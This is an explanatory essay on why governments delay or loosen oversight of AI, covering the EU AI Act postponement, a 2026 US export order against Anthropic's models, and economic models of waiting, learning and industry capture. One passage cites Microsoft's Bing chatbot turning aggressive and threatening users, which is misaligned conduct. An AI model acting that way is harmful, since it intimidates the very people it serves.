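# When governments hold back on oversight of fast-growing AI industries

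## What holding back means and how to recognise it

Governments often postpone rules for a fast-growing industry, narrow them or leave them unenforced. Artificial intelligence is the latest such industry, and in the summer of 2026 two governments moved in opposite directions on regulating it.

The European Union's AI Act was due to impose duties from 2 August 2026 on high-risk AI systems, the Act's term for AI used in listed sensitive settings such as hiring, credit or policing. Six days before that date, an amending regulation took effect. It postponed the duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for systems inside other products, according to Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026).

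In the United States, the Trump administration had rejected mandatory review of AI models, and its executive order of 2 June 2026 made vetting before release voluntary for developers. But ten days later the Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had gone on general release that week. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so the company switched both models off for everyone.

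Oversight means the rules on an industry and the testing, inspection and enforcement that make companies follow them. Regulatory restraint is a government's choice to delay, narrow or not enforce rules it has the power to adopt or apply. The EU's postponement looks like restraint and the American order like the opposite.

The American case also requires defining three terms. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the set changes with each major release. Lawmakers need a fixed threshold and have tried to set one by the amount of computation used in training. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025) reported that a US rule of January 2025 covered certain models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, a level that the Commerce Department believed no model had yet reached. A dual-use product has both civilian uses and military or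 otherwise dangerous ones, so it brings in income but also threatens security. For instance, a model that finds flaws in software helps the software's owner to repair them and a hostile intelligence service to exploit them. An export control legally restricts giving foreign countries or foreign nationals access to goods, software or technology. It can also apply inside the country, as the order of June 2026 did to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States.

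This contrast raises three questions. When do governments hold back from overseeing a growing industry? Does AI fit the pattern of earlier industries? And does the dual-use nature of frontier models hasten or delay their oversight?

### The forms restraint takes

A government can hold back at any stage of regulation, from deciding whether to legislate to inspecting companies. It commonly does so in six ways.

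- A statutory moratorium is a law that forbids a regulator or a lower government to make certain rules for a set time. In 2004 the US Congress largely barred the Federal Aviation Administration from writing safety rules for passengers on private spacecraft for eight years, and it has since extended the ban.
- A postponed start date leaves a law on the books and moves the day on which it begins to apply, as the EU did for high-risk AI systems.
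- A grace period is a time after a law takes effect during which breaches go unpunished. California's consumer privacy law took effect in January 2020, but the state's attorney general could not enforce it until July.
- Non-enforcement leaves a rule in force on paper only. The Trump administration adopted a policy of not enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule, the export rule of January 2025 with the computing threshold.
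- Preemption means that a higher government's law displaces the laws of lower ones. It amounts to restraint when no new rule fills the gap: the US Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 phased out federal control of air fares and forbade the states to regulate fares themselves.
- Voluntary commitments can take the place of duties. The order of 2 June 2026 set up federal vetting of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, and developers may decline to take part, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

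These forms differ in how a government ends them. Lifting a moratorium early usually takes a vote in the legislature, while an agency can often drop a policy of non-enforcement by announcing the change. In *Voting for Forbearance* (2015), a study of how Latin American politicians treat squatters and street vendors, the political scientist Alisha Holland defines forbearance as government leniency towards breaches of the law that is both intentional and revocable. The people who benefit know that the sanction may return, and the politicians who grant the leniency keep some leverage over them.

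Leniency can also win votes. In Holland's survey experiment in Bogotá, 60 per cent of poor voters believed that a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, compared with 25 per cent for a candidate who planned to enforce it. These voters were judging property laws that poor people tend to break, so the figures are weak evidence about leniency towards software companies. But they do suggest that laws can go unenforced for reasons other than state weakness or bribery.

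### What only looks like restraint

A missing rule does not prove that anyone held back. In *Inaction and public policy*, McConnell and 't Hart (2019) sort policymakers' inaction into five types by its cause. Inaction is calculated when officials decide not to act, or not to act yet. It is ideological when they believe the matter belongs to markets or citizens, and imposed when powerful opponents would block any measure. It is reluctant when officials lack the money or tools, and inadvertent when they never notice the problem.

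Regulatory restraint includes calculated and ideological inaction. Whether imposed inaction also counts depends on who made the choice. If an industry lobby persuades a parliament to drop a bill, the parliament has held back, but the ministry that drafted the bill has not.

Slow procedure can leave an industry without rules for years, even when everyone involved wants them. Agencies have to consult, publish drafts and answer objections, and legislatures have to agree on a text. The EU's postponement had to take effect before a fixed deadline, yet it still took eight months from the European Commission's proposal on 19 November 2025 to its entry into force on 27 July 2026, according to the dates in White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). A long delay is evidence of restraint only if somebody prolonged it, for example by taking a vote off the agenda or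 leaving a finished draft unsigned.

A shortage of staff or technical standards is harder to distinguish from restraint. For Holland, a state is forbearing only if it could punish offenders and chooses not to; if it cannot punish them, it is weak. A regulator without engineers cannot test an AI model, and a company cannot easily show that its system is accurate enough until someone has specified how to measure accuracy. But Holland also points out that governments can avoid enforcing rules by withdrawing resources, so the budget record matters as well as the headcount. If a regulator asked for inspectors and the finance ministry refused in order to spare the industry, the shortage is a form of restraint.

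A reasoned finding that no rule is needed is also different, because the regulator has examined the danger. Such findings are often sound. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, many new technologies cause harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory still burns fuel and emits pollutants whose effects scientists understand and which regulators already know how to limit. A regulator that examines such a factory and adds no rules has made no concession to the industry's growth. Unlike mere delay, such a finding leaves a record of the danger considered, the evidence on it and the existing law that covers it.

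### A three-part test

A case counts as regulatory restraint for the sake of growth if it meets three conditions.

1. The government had the power to adopt or apply a rule, or a concrete proposal for one lay before it.
2. The government postponed the rule, narrowed it or did not use it.
3. The industry's growth was a stated reason, or documents show that it was one.

The condition on power excludes rules that nobody could have adopted. McConnell and 't Hart similarly count inaction only where other plausible interventions were available. But whether a government has the power can be disputed, as the American order shows. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department said that remote access to software in the cloud, without a transfer of the technology itself, is not an export. Mayer Brown notes that industry relied widely on those opinions and that a bill to give the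 department authority over remote access was still before Congress. Officials therefore had reason to think they lacked the power, so the department's failure to use export law against a hosted AI model before June 2026 is weak evidence of restraint.

The condition on retreat applies to individual rules, because a government can loosen some while tightening others. The EU regulation that postponed the high-risk duties also banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent, so the postponement can be a case of restraint even if the regulation as a whole is not. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies against reading the new law as a broad pause on AI regulation.

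Motive is the hardest condition to establish. A growth motive here includes the wish to attract investment, create jobs or keep up with foreign competitors. Governments seldom give a single reason, and McConnell and 't Hart concede that observers will often dispute whether a government's inaction was calculated, reluctant or inadvertent. The best evidence is a minister's speech, an impact assessment or an internal paper from the time of the decision. The timing of a delay, or the fact that companies profited from it, is not enough to establish motive.

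The AI Diffusion Rule meets all three parts of the test. The rule was in force, the administration chose not to enforce it, and when the Commerce Department announced the change in May 2025, it argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation. The EU's postponement clearly meets the conditions on power and retreat, but its motive is mixed. *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, describes the aims as reducing the regulatory burden and dealing with acknowledged implementation problems. Reducing the burden is a growth motive, but the implementation problems may simply mean that the standards and staff were not ready. Deciding how much weight each reason carried takes more evidence than the regulation's stated aims.

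The test identifies only whether a government is holding back. A government may be right to hold back for the sake of growth.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Whether holding back is right depends largely on timing, and the standard account of why timing is difficult comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he set out two conditions for avoiding a technology's harms. People must know that the technology has, or will have, harmful effects, and they must be able to change it to avoid them. These conditions rarely hold at the same time. While a technology is young, a government could change it easily but does not know enough about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the harms are clear, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of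 control*).

*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the motor car. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were built and used, but they could not have foreseen air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Decades later everyone could see the damage, but other technologies had grown up around the car, and changing it meant changing them too. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that this entrenchment is also political, because groups with an interest in the technology's survival gather around it and resist control.

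People cite the dilemma both for acting early and for waiting. Collingridge himself had little faith in prediction and focused on the late stage. He advised societies to prefer decisions whose mistakes come to light quickly and are easy to undo. His other remedies include keeping several technical options open and managing entrenchment before it becomes hard to reverse. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers invoke the dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

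Croy pointed out that Collingridge's advice relies on the foresight he denied. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, for monitoring and for spare options, and nobody can judge how much to spend without some estimate of how bad the mistakes will be. Croy answered that ignorance comes in degrees. Hardly anyone in 1908 could have predicted the effects of the car, but people in 1990 could say a good deal about the effects of an electric car. This seems right, and it weakens any claim that a government must wait because a technology is new.

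The historical record also counts against the strict form of the dilemma. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds that industrial countries have controlled many technological risks well. It treats knowledge and control as separate conditions that vary from case to case. Nuclear power and civil aviation have rare, complicated failures that are hard to predict, but good control made up for this poor knowledge. Competent organisations run these technologies at a limited number of sites or with standardised equipment, and engineers can build in layers of protection. Technologies whose capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined are among the hardest cases. The article also discusses the ecologists Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, who argue that when the safe level of exploitation of fisheries and similar resources is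 uncertain, political pressure favours the optimistic estimate. If that holds for technology too, the claim that too little is known to act will sometimes reflect the interests of those who gain from delay.

Frontier models combine features of the easy and the hard cases. Their harms are difficult to list in advance because their capabilities are broad and loosely defined, but control can be quick when the developer runs the model on its own servers. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 in the afternoon, and the company announced the same day that it was withdrawing a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Control at that point was still costly, as Collingridge would have expected.

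## When waiting to learn is the better policy

Collingridge advised societies to favour decisions that they can easily undo, and economists have a way to measure the value of that flexibility. The option value of waiting is what a decision-maker gains by postponing a choice until more information is available. The idea comes from finance. A company with the right, but not the duty, to build a factory can watch the market before it spends anything, so the right has value even if the company never builds.

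Rinehart (2025) applies the idea to AI in *The Value of Waiting*, a post for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. He argues that because regulators can act now or hold their authority in reserve, anyone proposing a new rule should also account for the flexibility it would use up. The value of that flexibility depends on what happens during the wait.

### A two-period example

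Suppose a government is deciding whether to regulate a new technology over two periods. A rule costs society C = 10 in each period it applies, mostly in lost or delayed benefits, and prevents all harm. The technology has a probability p = 0.2 of being dangerous. If it is, it does harm H = 40 in each period without a rule. At the end of period one, everyone learns whether it is dangerous.

A government that regulates in period one incurs a cost of C = 10. In period two it lifts the rule if the technology is safe and keeps it if the technology is dangerous, at an expected cost of pC = 2. The total expected cost is C + pC = 12.

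A government that waits spends nothing on regulation in period one but risks the harm, an expected loss of pH = 8. In period two it regulates only if the technology is dangerous, which again has an expected cost of pC = 2. The expected total is pH + pC = 10.

Period two costs the same either way, so the choice depends only on period one. Waiting costs less whenever pH is below C, which here means whenever H is below 50.

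Fast growth raises H, because more people use the technology and it can do more. If only H doubles, to 80, waiting costs 18 and regulating at once still costs 12. But growth can also raise C, since a larger industry has more to lose from a rule. If both double, waiting costs 20 and regulating at once costs 24, so waiting still costs less. Growth is therefore a reason to act early only if the harm grows faster than the cost of the rule.

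The example also assumes that the government can lift the rule, can withdraw the technology, and learns the truth whatever it does. The table shows the expected cost of each policy when one of these assumptions fails.

| Case | Regulate now | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Base example | 12 | 10 |
| Harm doubles to 80 | 12 | 18 |
| The government cannot lift the rule | 20 | 10 |
| Nobody can withdraw the technology once it is in use | 12 | 16 |
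| The danger shows only in use | 18 | 10 |

If the rule is permanent, the government pays 10 in both periods. If the technology is permanent, a government that waits faces an expected harm of 8 in both periods. If the danger becomes apparent only when the technology is used, a government that regulated in period one knows no more in period two, so its best choice then is to drop the rule and accept the expected harm of 8.

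Economists who model the regulation of AI disagree mainly about how society learns of a danger.

### If knowledge comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast an economy should adopt a technology that speeds up growth but may turn out to have disastrous uses. In their model, each sector can keep an old technology or switch to the new one. A disaster may come at an unknown date. If it does, every sector using the new technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's power, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. Each year without a disaster makes society more confident that none is coming, whether or not anyone uses the technology.

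A sector should switch once the gain from doing so exceeds the expected loss. When the new technology suits all sectors equally well, the condition can be written as

N − O > μλη × [O ÷ (ρ − gₒ) + (δ − 1)N ÷ (ρ − gₙ)]

Here N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology. The probability that a disaster is coming is μ, the yearly rate at which it would strike is λ, and the chance that the sector cannot switch back is η. The terms in brackets are what the sector loses if it cannot switch back, namely the future output of the old technology and the future damage beyond what the new technology produces. The damage is δ times output, society's discount rate is ρ, and the growth rates of the old and new technologies are gₒ and gₙ.

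Adoption should therefore be gradual. Sectors with little potential for damage go first, and others follow as μ falls, slowly at first and then faster. More surprisingly, if the damage in a disaster would exceed the technology's output, a faster-growing technology calls for slower adoption, at least after an initial period. One reason is that the damage grows with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 per cent, dividing a year's net damage by ρ − gₙ, the discount rate minus the growth rate, multiplies it by about 71 if growth is 2.6 per cent and by 500 if growth is 3.8 per cent. The other reason is that a short delay sacrifices little of the total benefit when most of it lies far in the future.

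Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20 per cent probability of disaster, an average wait of twenty years if one is coming, and an even chance that a sector cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. With these values, faster growth makes adoption start earlier but finish later. If the new technology grows at 2.6 per cent a year, the formula has the first sectors switching after about 18 years, and full adoption should take about 40. At 3.8 per cent, the formula has them switching after about 9 years, and full adoption should take almost 60. Full adoption takes this long because the probability of disaster falls slowly: after twenty years without one, it is still about 8 per cent.

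These figures depend on the formula's assumptions, so they are not a timetable for AI. If a disaster would strike after two years on average instead of twenty, the formula gives full adoption in about 12 years in the slower case. Much of the gap between 40 and 60 years also comes from setting the faster growth rate just below the discount rate. If the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, the best policy is to adopt faster when growth is faster. But when the size of the damage is uncertain, any chance that it is large makes the best delay longer.

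Acemoglu and Lensman also find that companies left to themselves adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may adopt it in the wrong order too, since the uses that harm society most can be profitable. For example, AI-made disinformation might damage democracy and still earn money for a social media platform. A separate tax for each sector would correct both errors, but setting those taxes requires detailed knowledge of the damages. A simpler policy bars the sectors with the greatest potential for harm from using the technology until a set date and leaves the others unrestricted. Acemoglu and Lensman show that some version of this policy is always better than no regulation, and they compare it to the high-risk categories in the EU's AI Act.

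In this model, society gains by postponing the technology. Postponement usually requires a rule, so a government would be wrong to cite the result as a reason to leave AI unregulated.

### If knowledge comes with use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), the economist Joshua Gans assumes that the harms of AI come to light only when people use it. This one change often leads him to the opposite conclusion. His model also has two periods, and a planner chooses how widely to allow AI in the first. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals the scale of use. Full use is certain to reveal the harm, use at a tenth of full scale has a one in ten chance of revealing it, and the planner learns nothing under a complete ban.

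A planner who can reverse adoption has a reason to speed it up. In the earlier example, the benefit is 10 per period, the damage is 40 if AI is harmful, and there is no discounting. A planner who could not learn would allow AI only if the probability of harm were below 25 per cent. A planner who learns from use should allow it in full up to a probability of 40 per cent. At 40 per cent, the expected loss in period one is 6 and the expected gain in period two is also 6, because the planner will have stopped AI by then if it proved harmful.

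If adoption is irreversible, learning from use pulls optimists and pessimists towards the middle. A planner who put the probability of harm at 20 per cent would allow full use if no learning were possible. Since use does bring knowledge, the planner does better to start at two-thirds of full scale and keep the rest out of danger until the first results are in. A planner who put it at 26 per cent would otherwise allow nothing, but should now allow a little under half. (These figures follow from Gans's payoff functions, because the threshold formulas printed in his January 2024 manuscript contain algebraic slips.)

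Gans traces his disagreement with Acemoglu and Lensman to their assumption that society can discover the danger without putting the technology on the market, which he calls "lab learning". Under that assumption, delay sacrifices only some of the technology's benefits, but if society can learn only through use, delay sacrifices knowledge too. The two papers largely agree that irreversibility gives a planner who is inclined to adopt a reason to hold back. Acemoglu and Lensman list experimental early adoption in a few sectors as a subject for further work.

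The right assumption depends on the harm. Gans expects laboratory tests to work well where the test resembles real use, as with medicines and building materials, and badly where people change their behaviour in response. For example, generative AI may demotivate students at first by making their work harder to assess, but later give them personal tuition, a benefit that a short trial would miss. Testers can find out before a frontier model is released whether it helps an attacker break into computer systems, but not how it will change hiring or schoolwork. Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption therefore suits many security risks, and Gans's suits most social effects.

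Gans also considers policies that limit the damage once it appears, such as spending on cybersecurity or social insurance. These make wide use less dangerous, but they weaken his argument for hurrying when adoption is reversible, because discovering a harm early is less useful when the harm is smaller. He also recommends public funding for several AI designs at once. Otherwise, a regulator may discover a harm only after the dominant design has advanced so far that no practical alternative exists. Collingridge had recommended keeping technical options open for the same reason.

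### When companies know more than the regulator

Both models assume that evidence reaches the regulator as soon as it exists. In practice, the companies hold much of it and may prefer not to share it.

*Regulating an Innovative Industry* (Callander and Li, 2024) models a regulator who must approve or prohibit an innovation and can rely only on the companies' recommendations. One company, the incumbent, already serves the market, and the others earn nothing unless the innovation is approved. The companies know how good every product would be, while the regulator knows only the odds. If the regulator approves the innovation, the company with the best product takes the whole market.

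An incumbent with no rivals gives honest advice, because it profits from the innovation only when society gains too. Once it faces entrants, it recommends the innovation only if it would win the new market and earn more than it does now. It therefore opposes useful innovations that would displace it. Entrants recommend the innovation whenever they would win, even with a harmful product, so the regulator learns nothing about quality from their advice.

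A regulator who prohibits by default will listen only to the incumbent, and this becomes a bigger problem as more companies compete. Each company is equally likely to have the best product, so with ten companies the incumbent has it one time in ten, and the regulator approves the innovation at most that often, however good the products are. If there are enough companies, a regulator who is less afraid of harm will approve by default, and the typical mistake is then to let a harmful product through.

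Callander and Li see the first pattern in the early history of FM radio. In the 1930s the dominant American broadcaster, RCA, told the Federal Communications Commission that FM signals would interfere with AM radio and with television. The commission, unable to test the claim, restricted FM, and the public went without the better technology for well over a decade.

Their result applies to innovations that are hard to reverse and can't be tried out on a small scale. It does not apply where companies can give the regulator evidence it can check, such as test results. For AI, the result is therefore more useful for assessing arguments about long-run effects on society than arguments about what an AI system can do. It also assumes that companies with nothing to gain stay silent, though the underlying model has another equilibrium in which all companies tell the truth. A regulator who waits for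 companies to volunteer what they know may learn very little, however many companies are competing.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, assume the regulator knows even less. In their model, a developer learns about a technology's dangers while building it and shares nothing. The regulator doesn't know whether the developer will learn anything, what it will learn, or how quickly. Development is irreversible, and given the same information, the developer would want to take it at least as far as the regulator would. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy that does best when the developer learns in whatever way hurts the regulator most under that policy.

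The solution is to charge the developer a fixed fee for starting work, not tax it further below a set quota, and require it to stop at the quota. The quota could limit the computation used to train a model, or how widely a company rolls out a product. Below the quota, no tax distorts the developer's response to bad news. The developer is keener to continue than the regulator, so if the developer wants to stop, the regulator will too. A tax that rose with progress could make the developer give up on work that the regulator wanted to continue.

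The quota guards against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. As development continues without a disaster, the developer becomes just confident enough to keep going when the regulator, with the same information, would stop. Without a quota, the regulator's losses in such a case have no upper limit. The regulator can raise the quota later, but should do so only when its own knowledge improves, not because the industry has become more confident. It therefore needs its own experts.

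A worst-case rule is pessimistic, so a regulator with a reliable source of evidence could do better with a more flexible policy. The right quota also depends on how likely the regulator initially thought harm was, which is usually the point in dispute.

### The policy case for waiting

Rinehart responds to those who fear delay that the United States already has many laws that cover AI. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, and adds consumer protection, product recalls and court cases on discrimination by algorithms. In the two-period example, existing law lowers H during the wait, which strengthens the case for waiting. But it lowers H only for the harms it covers, and much of it applies after someone has been hurt.

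Rinehart also argues that for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. But detection requires someone with access to the models and a duty to report what they find, and companies may not accept either unless a rule requires it. The option to regulate later also has value only if the regulator can still use it. Callander (2025), in *Regulating AI*, argues that by the time the regulator knows which rule to write, the industry may have grown strong enough to block it.

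In comments to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research group, recommends a more active kind of waiting that it calls "strategic forbearance". Agencies would apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety, allow AI to operate under waivers and pilot programmes, and collect evidence before anyone wrote AI-specific rules. ICLE argues that because AI has so many uses, early rules would ban some beneficial ones and miss some real harms.

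ICLE's main precedent is the spaceflight moratorium of 2004. During the moratorium, the Federal Aviation Administration still licensed launches, investigated accidents and enforced safety standards for the general public. Operators had to warn passengers of the risks in writing and obtain their consent. ICLE credits the law with helping to build a thriving space industry and with producing the flight data that the agency can now base its standards on.

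This precedent supports waiting when the people at risk are few and have consented. Loan applicants rejected by an AI system have not consented, and neither have patients at a hospital where an AI-assisted attack has shut down the computers.

ICLE's evidence on the cost of acting too early is mixed. It cites an estimate by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another think tank, that differing state privacy laws could cost companies more than $1 trillion over ten years. That cost comes from inconsistency between states, and a single early national rule could avoid much of it.

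A case from the car industry shows how long an unsuitable rule can stay in force. In January 2018, General Motors asked for an exemption from vehicle standards written for human drivers. The road safety agency took 15 months to invite public comment, and the company withdrew its request in 2020 without receiving a decision.

ICLE therefore wants future AI rules to expire after a set time unless the government renews them. Expiry dates also help the case for acting early. In the two-period example, regulating at once costs 20 if the rule is permanent and 12 if it ends when the technology proves safe.

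### Rules that produce evidence

In *Regulation of Emerging Risk*, Wansley (2016) argues that American agencies predictably miss their chance to regulate new technologies. Administrative law requires agencies to gather a good deal of information before making a rule, so they put rules off while a technology's effects are uncertain. Meanwhile, the young industry consolidates and gains enough political influence to defeat a rule by the time an agency can justify one. Wansley applies this argument to fracking, electronic cigarettes and self-driving vehicles.

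Wansley proposes that agencies be able to ban a risky new technology temporarily while they organise experiments on it. The ban protects the public and preserves the political opportunity to regulate, and the experiments produce the evidence for a permanent rule sooner. He calls the ban a moratorium, but unlike the statutory moratorium on spaceflight rules, it halts the technology and leaves the agency free to regulate.

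The two-period example shows when this is worthwhile. If the harm is 80 and the danger shows only in use, unrestricted use in period one leads to a total cost of 18, and a complete ban to 20. If the government instead bans nine-tenths of use and runs a trial with the rest, and the trial settles whether the danger is real, the total cost is 12.6, made up of 9 for the ban, 1.6 for the expected harm in the trial and 2 for period two. With the original harm of 40, the same policy costs 11.8, so simply waiting is still cheaper at 10.

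The calculation assumes that a small trial gives a clear answer. In Gans's model, a trial at a tenth of full scale would reveal a danger only one time in ten. Wansley's experiments therefore have to reveal more than ordinary use at the same scale would, for instance by monitoring users closely or testing the riskiest applications first.

A ban is also a burdensome way to obtain evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) propose a less burdensome one in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They reply to politicians, investors and researchers who want stronger evidence before governments regulate AI. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill directed at future risks from advanced AI. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted new rules to wait until people understood what risks AI adds to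 those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors took a more moderate position in 2024, arguing that the more a policy commits a government, the stronger the evidence of risk should be.

Casper and colleagues answer by separating two kinds of rule. Substantive rules limit what developers may do with their systems, as food law bans certain ingredients. Process rules govern how developers work, as food law requires nutrition labels. They accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. Their fifteen proposals include registering frontier models with the government, independent risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found that the EU had fully adopted nine of the fifteen, while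 the United States had adopted one, a government institute to study AI.

They also doubt that good evidence will appear if governments wait. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot became aggressive and threatened users in early 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. An absence of accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine missions before it broke apart after launch in 1986. Koh and Sanguanmoo's weak optimism describes the same danger. Acemoglu and Lensman can treat years without a disaster as good news because in their model nobody can hide or overlook one.

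The two-period example gives a rough idea of what evidence is worth. If the government never found out whether the technology was dangerous, the policy with the lowest expected cost would be never to regulate, at 16. If it found out after period one, the expected cost would fall to 10. A reporting duty that supplied this knowledge would therefore be worth imposing if it cost less than 6.

Opponents object that reporting duties burden developers and may lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that the largest developers have already promised to do much of this, and that heavier rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded lawmakers. The first reply is weaker because smaller companies have made no such promises, and ICLE points out that they find the fixed costs of compliance hardest to absorb. A threshold that limits the duties to frontier model developers would meet most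 of that objection.

Casper and colleagues criticise Bommasani's group because five of its seventeen members had industry ties that the article did not list. Those ties are a reason to check the group's argument carefully, but they do not refute it. The two sides are fairly close, since Bommasani's group also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring. It left open whether regulators should make companies take part.

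### When a government can afford to wait

A government is justified in postponing limits on a technology if four conditions hold together.

1. The expected harm over the whole wait is smaller than the cost of the rule. The wait includes the time needed to pass the rule and apply it, and the harm has to include growth during that time. Even the EU's urgent amendment of its AI Act took eight months.
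2. The government can still stop the technology at the end of the wait. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did in June 2026. If it has published the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, nobody can recall the copies that people have downloaded.
3. Evidence will reach the regulator in the meantime. Somebody has to collect it, and the regulator needs access to findings that companies would prefer to keep private.
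4. The government has committed itself to a decision, by setting a review date or by naming an event that would end the wait. The American spaceflight law allowed safety rules early if a serious incident occurred.

Many everyday uses of AI can meet all four conditions. If an office program summarises documents badly, its users notice, the damage is usually small and they can stop using it. Restricting such programs in advance would do more harm than it prevented and would keep people from finding out where the programs fail. The conditions are much harder to meet for a frontier model that might help someone attack computer networks. Testers can look for that ability before release, so releasing the model is not the only way to learn about the danger, and a single serious attack may do more harm than a short delay.

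## How a growing industry gains power over its own rules

A government that waits to regulate will need both the technical means and the votes to act later. Callander argues in *Regulating AI* that a growing industry can take those votes away. He describes regulation as a race in which policymakers learn what rules a technology needs while the industry gains the power to block those rules.

The argument builds on Gans's assumption that knowledge comes with use, so policymakers learn which rule they need as the industry grows. But growth also gives the industry more political power, which it can use to block that rule. Gans studied cases where adoption is always reversible and cases where it never is. In Callander's version, adoption starts out reversible and becomes less so as the industry grows.

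### From market power to political power

Callander assumes elected officials care about votes. They can ignore a voter who has never heard of an issue or would not change her vote over it, so opinion polls are a poor guide to what a legislature will do. He takes this from the economist Mancur Olson, whose *The Logic of Collective Action* explains why small groups with large stakes often defeat large groups with small ones. Suppose a rule would cost ten companies $10 million each and save 100 million people $2 each. The public would gain twice what the companies lost. But each company has good reason to pay lobbyists, while few people would spend an afternoon campaigning for $2 they would get whether or not they helped.

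According to Callander, an organised group can deliver votes if it has many voters in its workforce and supply chain, public sympathy, money to give, or voters who live where the electoral system makes them count most. A large industry does not automatically have all four. AI companies have plenty of money but little public sympathy. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports that two-thirds of voters in the NBC exit poll of November 2026 said AI would do society more harm than good. Data centres give the industry a presence in many districts, but 63 per cent of registered voters in a CNBC survey said they would oppose one within ten miles of their homes, according to UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*.

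Callander adds that politics can lock in one design of the technology. The first companies in the market are the first to gain political influence, and they can lobby for standards that suit their approach. A newcomer with a different approach risks a law that shuts it out, so it copies the established approach. Other designs then go untried, which is the outcome Gans wanted public funding to prevent.

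Capture occurs when a regulator or legislature serves the industry it oversees instead of the public. The classic account is Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), although Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there. Stigler borrowed from Olson the idea that a compact group of producers organises more easily than its customers do, as ProMarket (2021) explains. Political parties need votes and resources, and an industry can supply both in return for favourable rules. An industry usually wants protection from new competitors most, because newcomers would claim a share of any cash subsidy.

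Stigler tested this on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to the roads. Limits were higher where farmers owned more trucks, where the roads were better, and where railways carried goods over longer distances and so faced less competition from trucks. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck's load to 7,000 pounds if it served two or more railway stations, but allowed 14,000 if it served only one and therefore could not compete with the train.

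His other evidence was weaker. When he tested whether larger and more urban occupations got licensing laws earlier, more than half of his estimates were statistically insignificant. A later article in ProMarket lists five core weaknesses in his paper and puts overclaiming first, citing his statement that industries acquire regulation "as a rule".

In Stigler's account, industries mainly want rules that protect them, while in Callander's, the industry mainly wants to avoid rules that restrict it. An industry can use the same money and votes for either purpose.

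### Politics in the two-period example

In the two-period example, regulating at once costs 12 and waiting costs 10. The second figure assumes that a government that discovers a danger can then pass a rule. Let q be the probability that the industry blocks it. Society then suffers harm of 40 in period two instead of paying 10 for the rule, a loss of 30. This can happen only if the technology is dangerous, which has a probability of 0.2, so waiting costs

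10 + (0.2 × 30 × q) = 10 + 6q

Waiting is cheaper than regulating at once only if q is below one third.

Early rules carry a political risk too. Let r be the probability that a rule stays in force after the technology has proved safe. An unnecessary rule costs 10 in period two, and the technology is safe with a probability of 0.8, so regulating at once costs 12 + 8r. Waiting is now cheaper if

q < 1/3 + 4r/3

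If r is one quarter, regulating at once costs 14, and waiting is cheaper if q is below two thirds. If r is above one half, waiting is cheaper whatever q is. A larger harm favours acting early. If H doubles to 80, waiting costs 18 + 14q, and regulating at once is cheaper unless r is above three quarters.

An industry strong enough to block a new rule may also be strong enough to get an old one repealed. Suppose it could get the early rule repealed with the same probability q, even after the danger had become clear. Regulating at once would then cost 12 + 6q + 8r, and waiting would cost at least 2 less at every value of q. Callander's argument for speed therefore works only if removing an existing rule is harder than blocking a new one.

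How hard a rule is to undo depends on what kind of rule it is. Passing or repealing a US statute requires the approval of both chambers of Congress, usually including 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and the bill must also survive a possible presidential veto. These hurdles favour existing law. State policies show a similar inertia. Those that narrowly won a referendum were far more likely to be in force decades later than those that narrowly lost. Executive action is easier to undo, as the Trump administration showed when it declined to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. Callander's argument is therefore stronger for statutes than for rules that a new president can drop.

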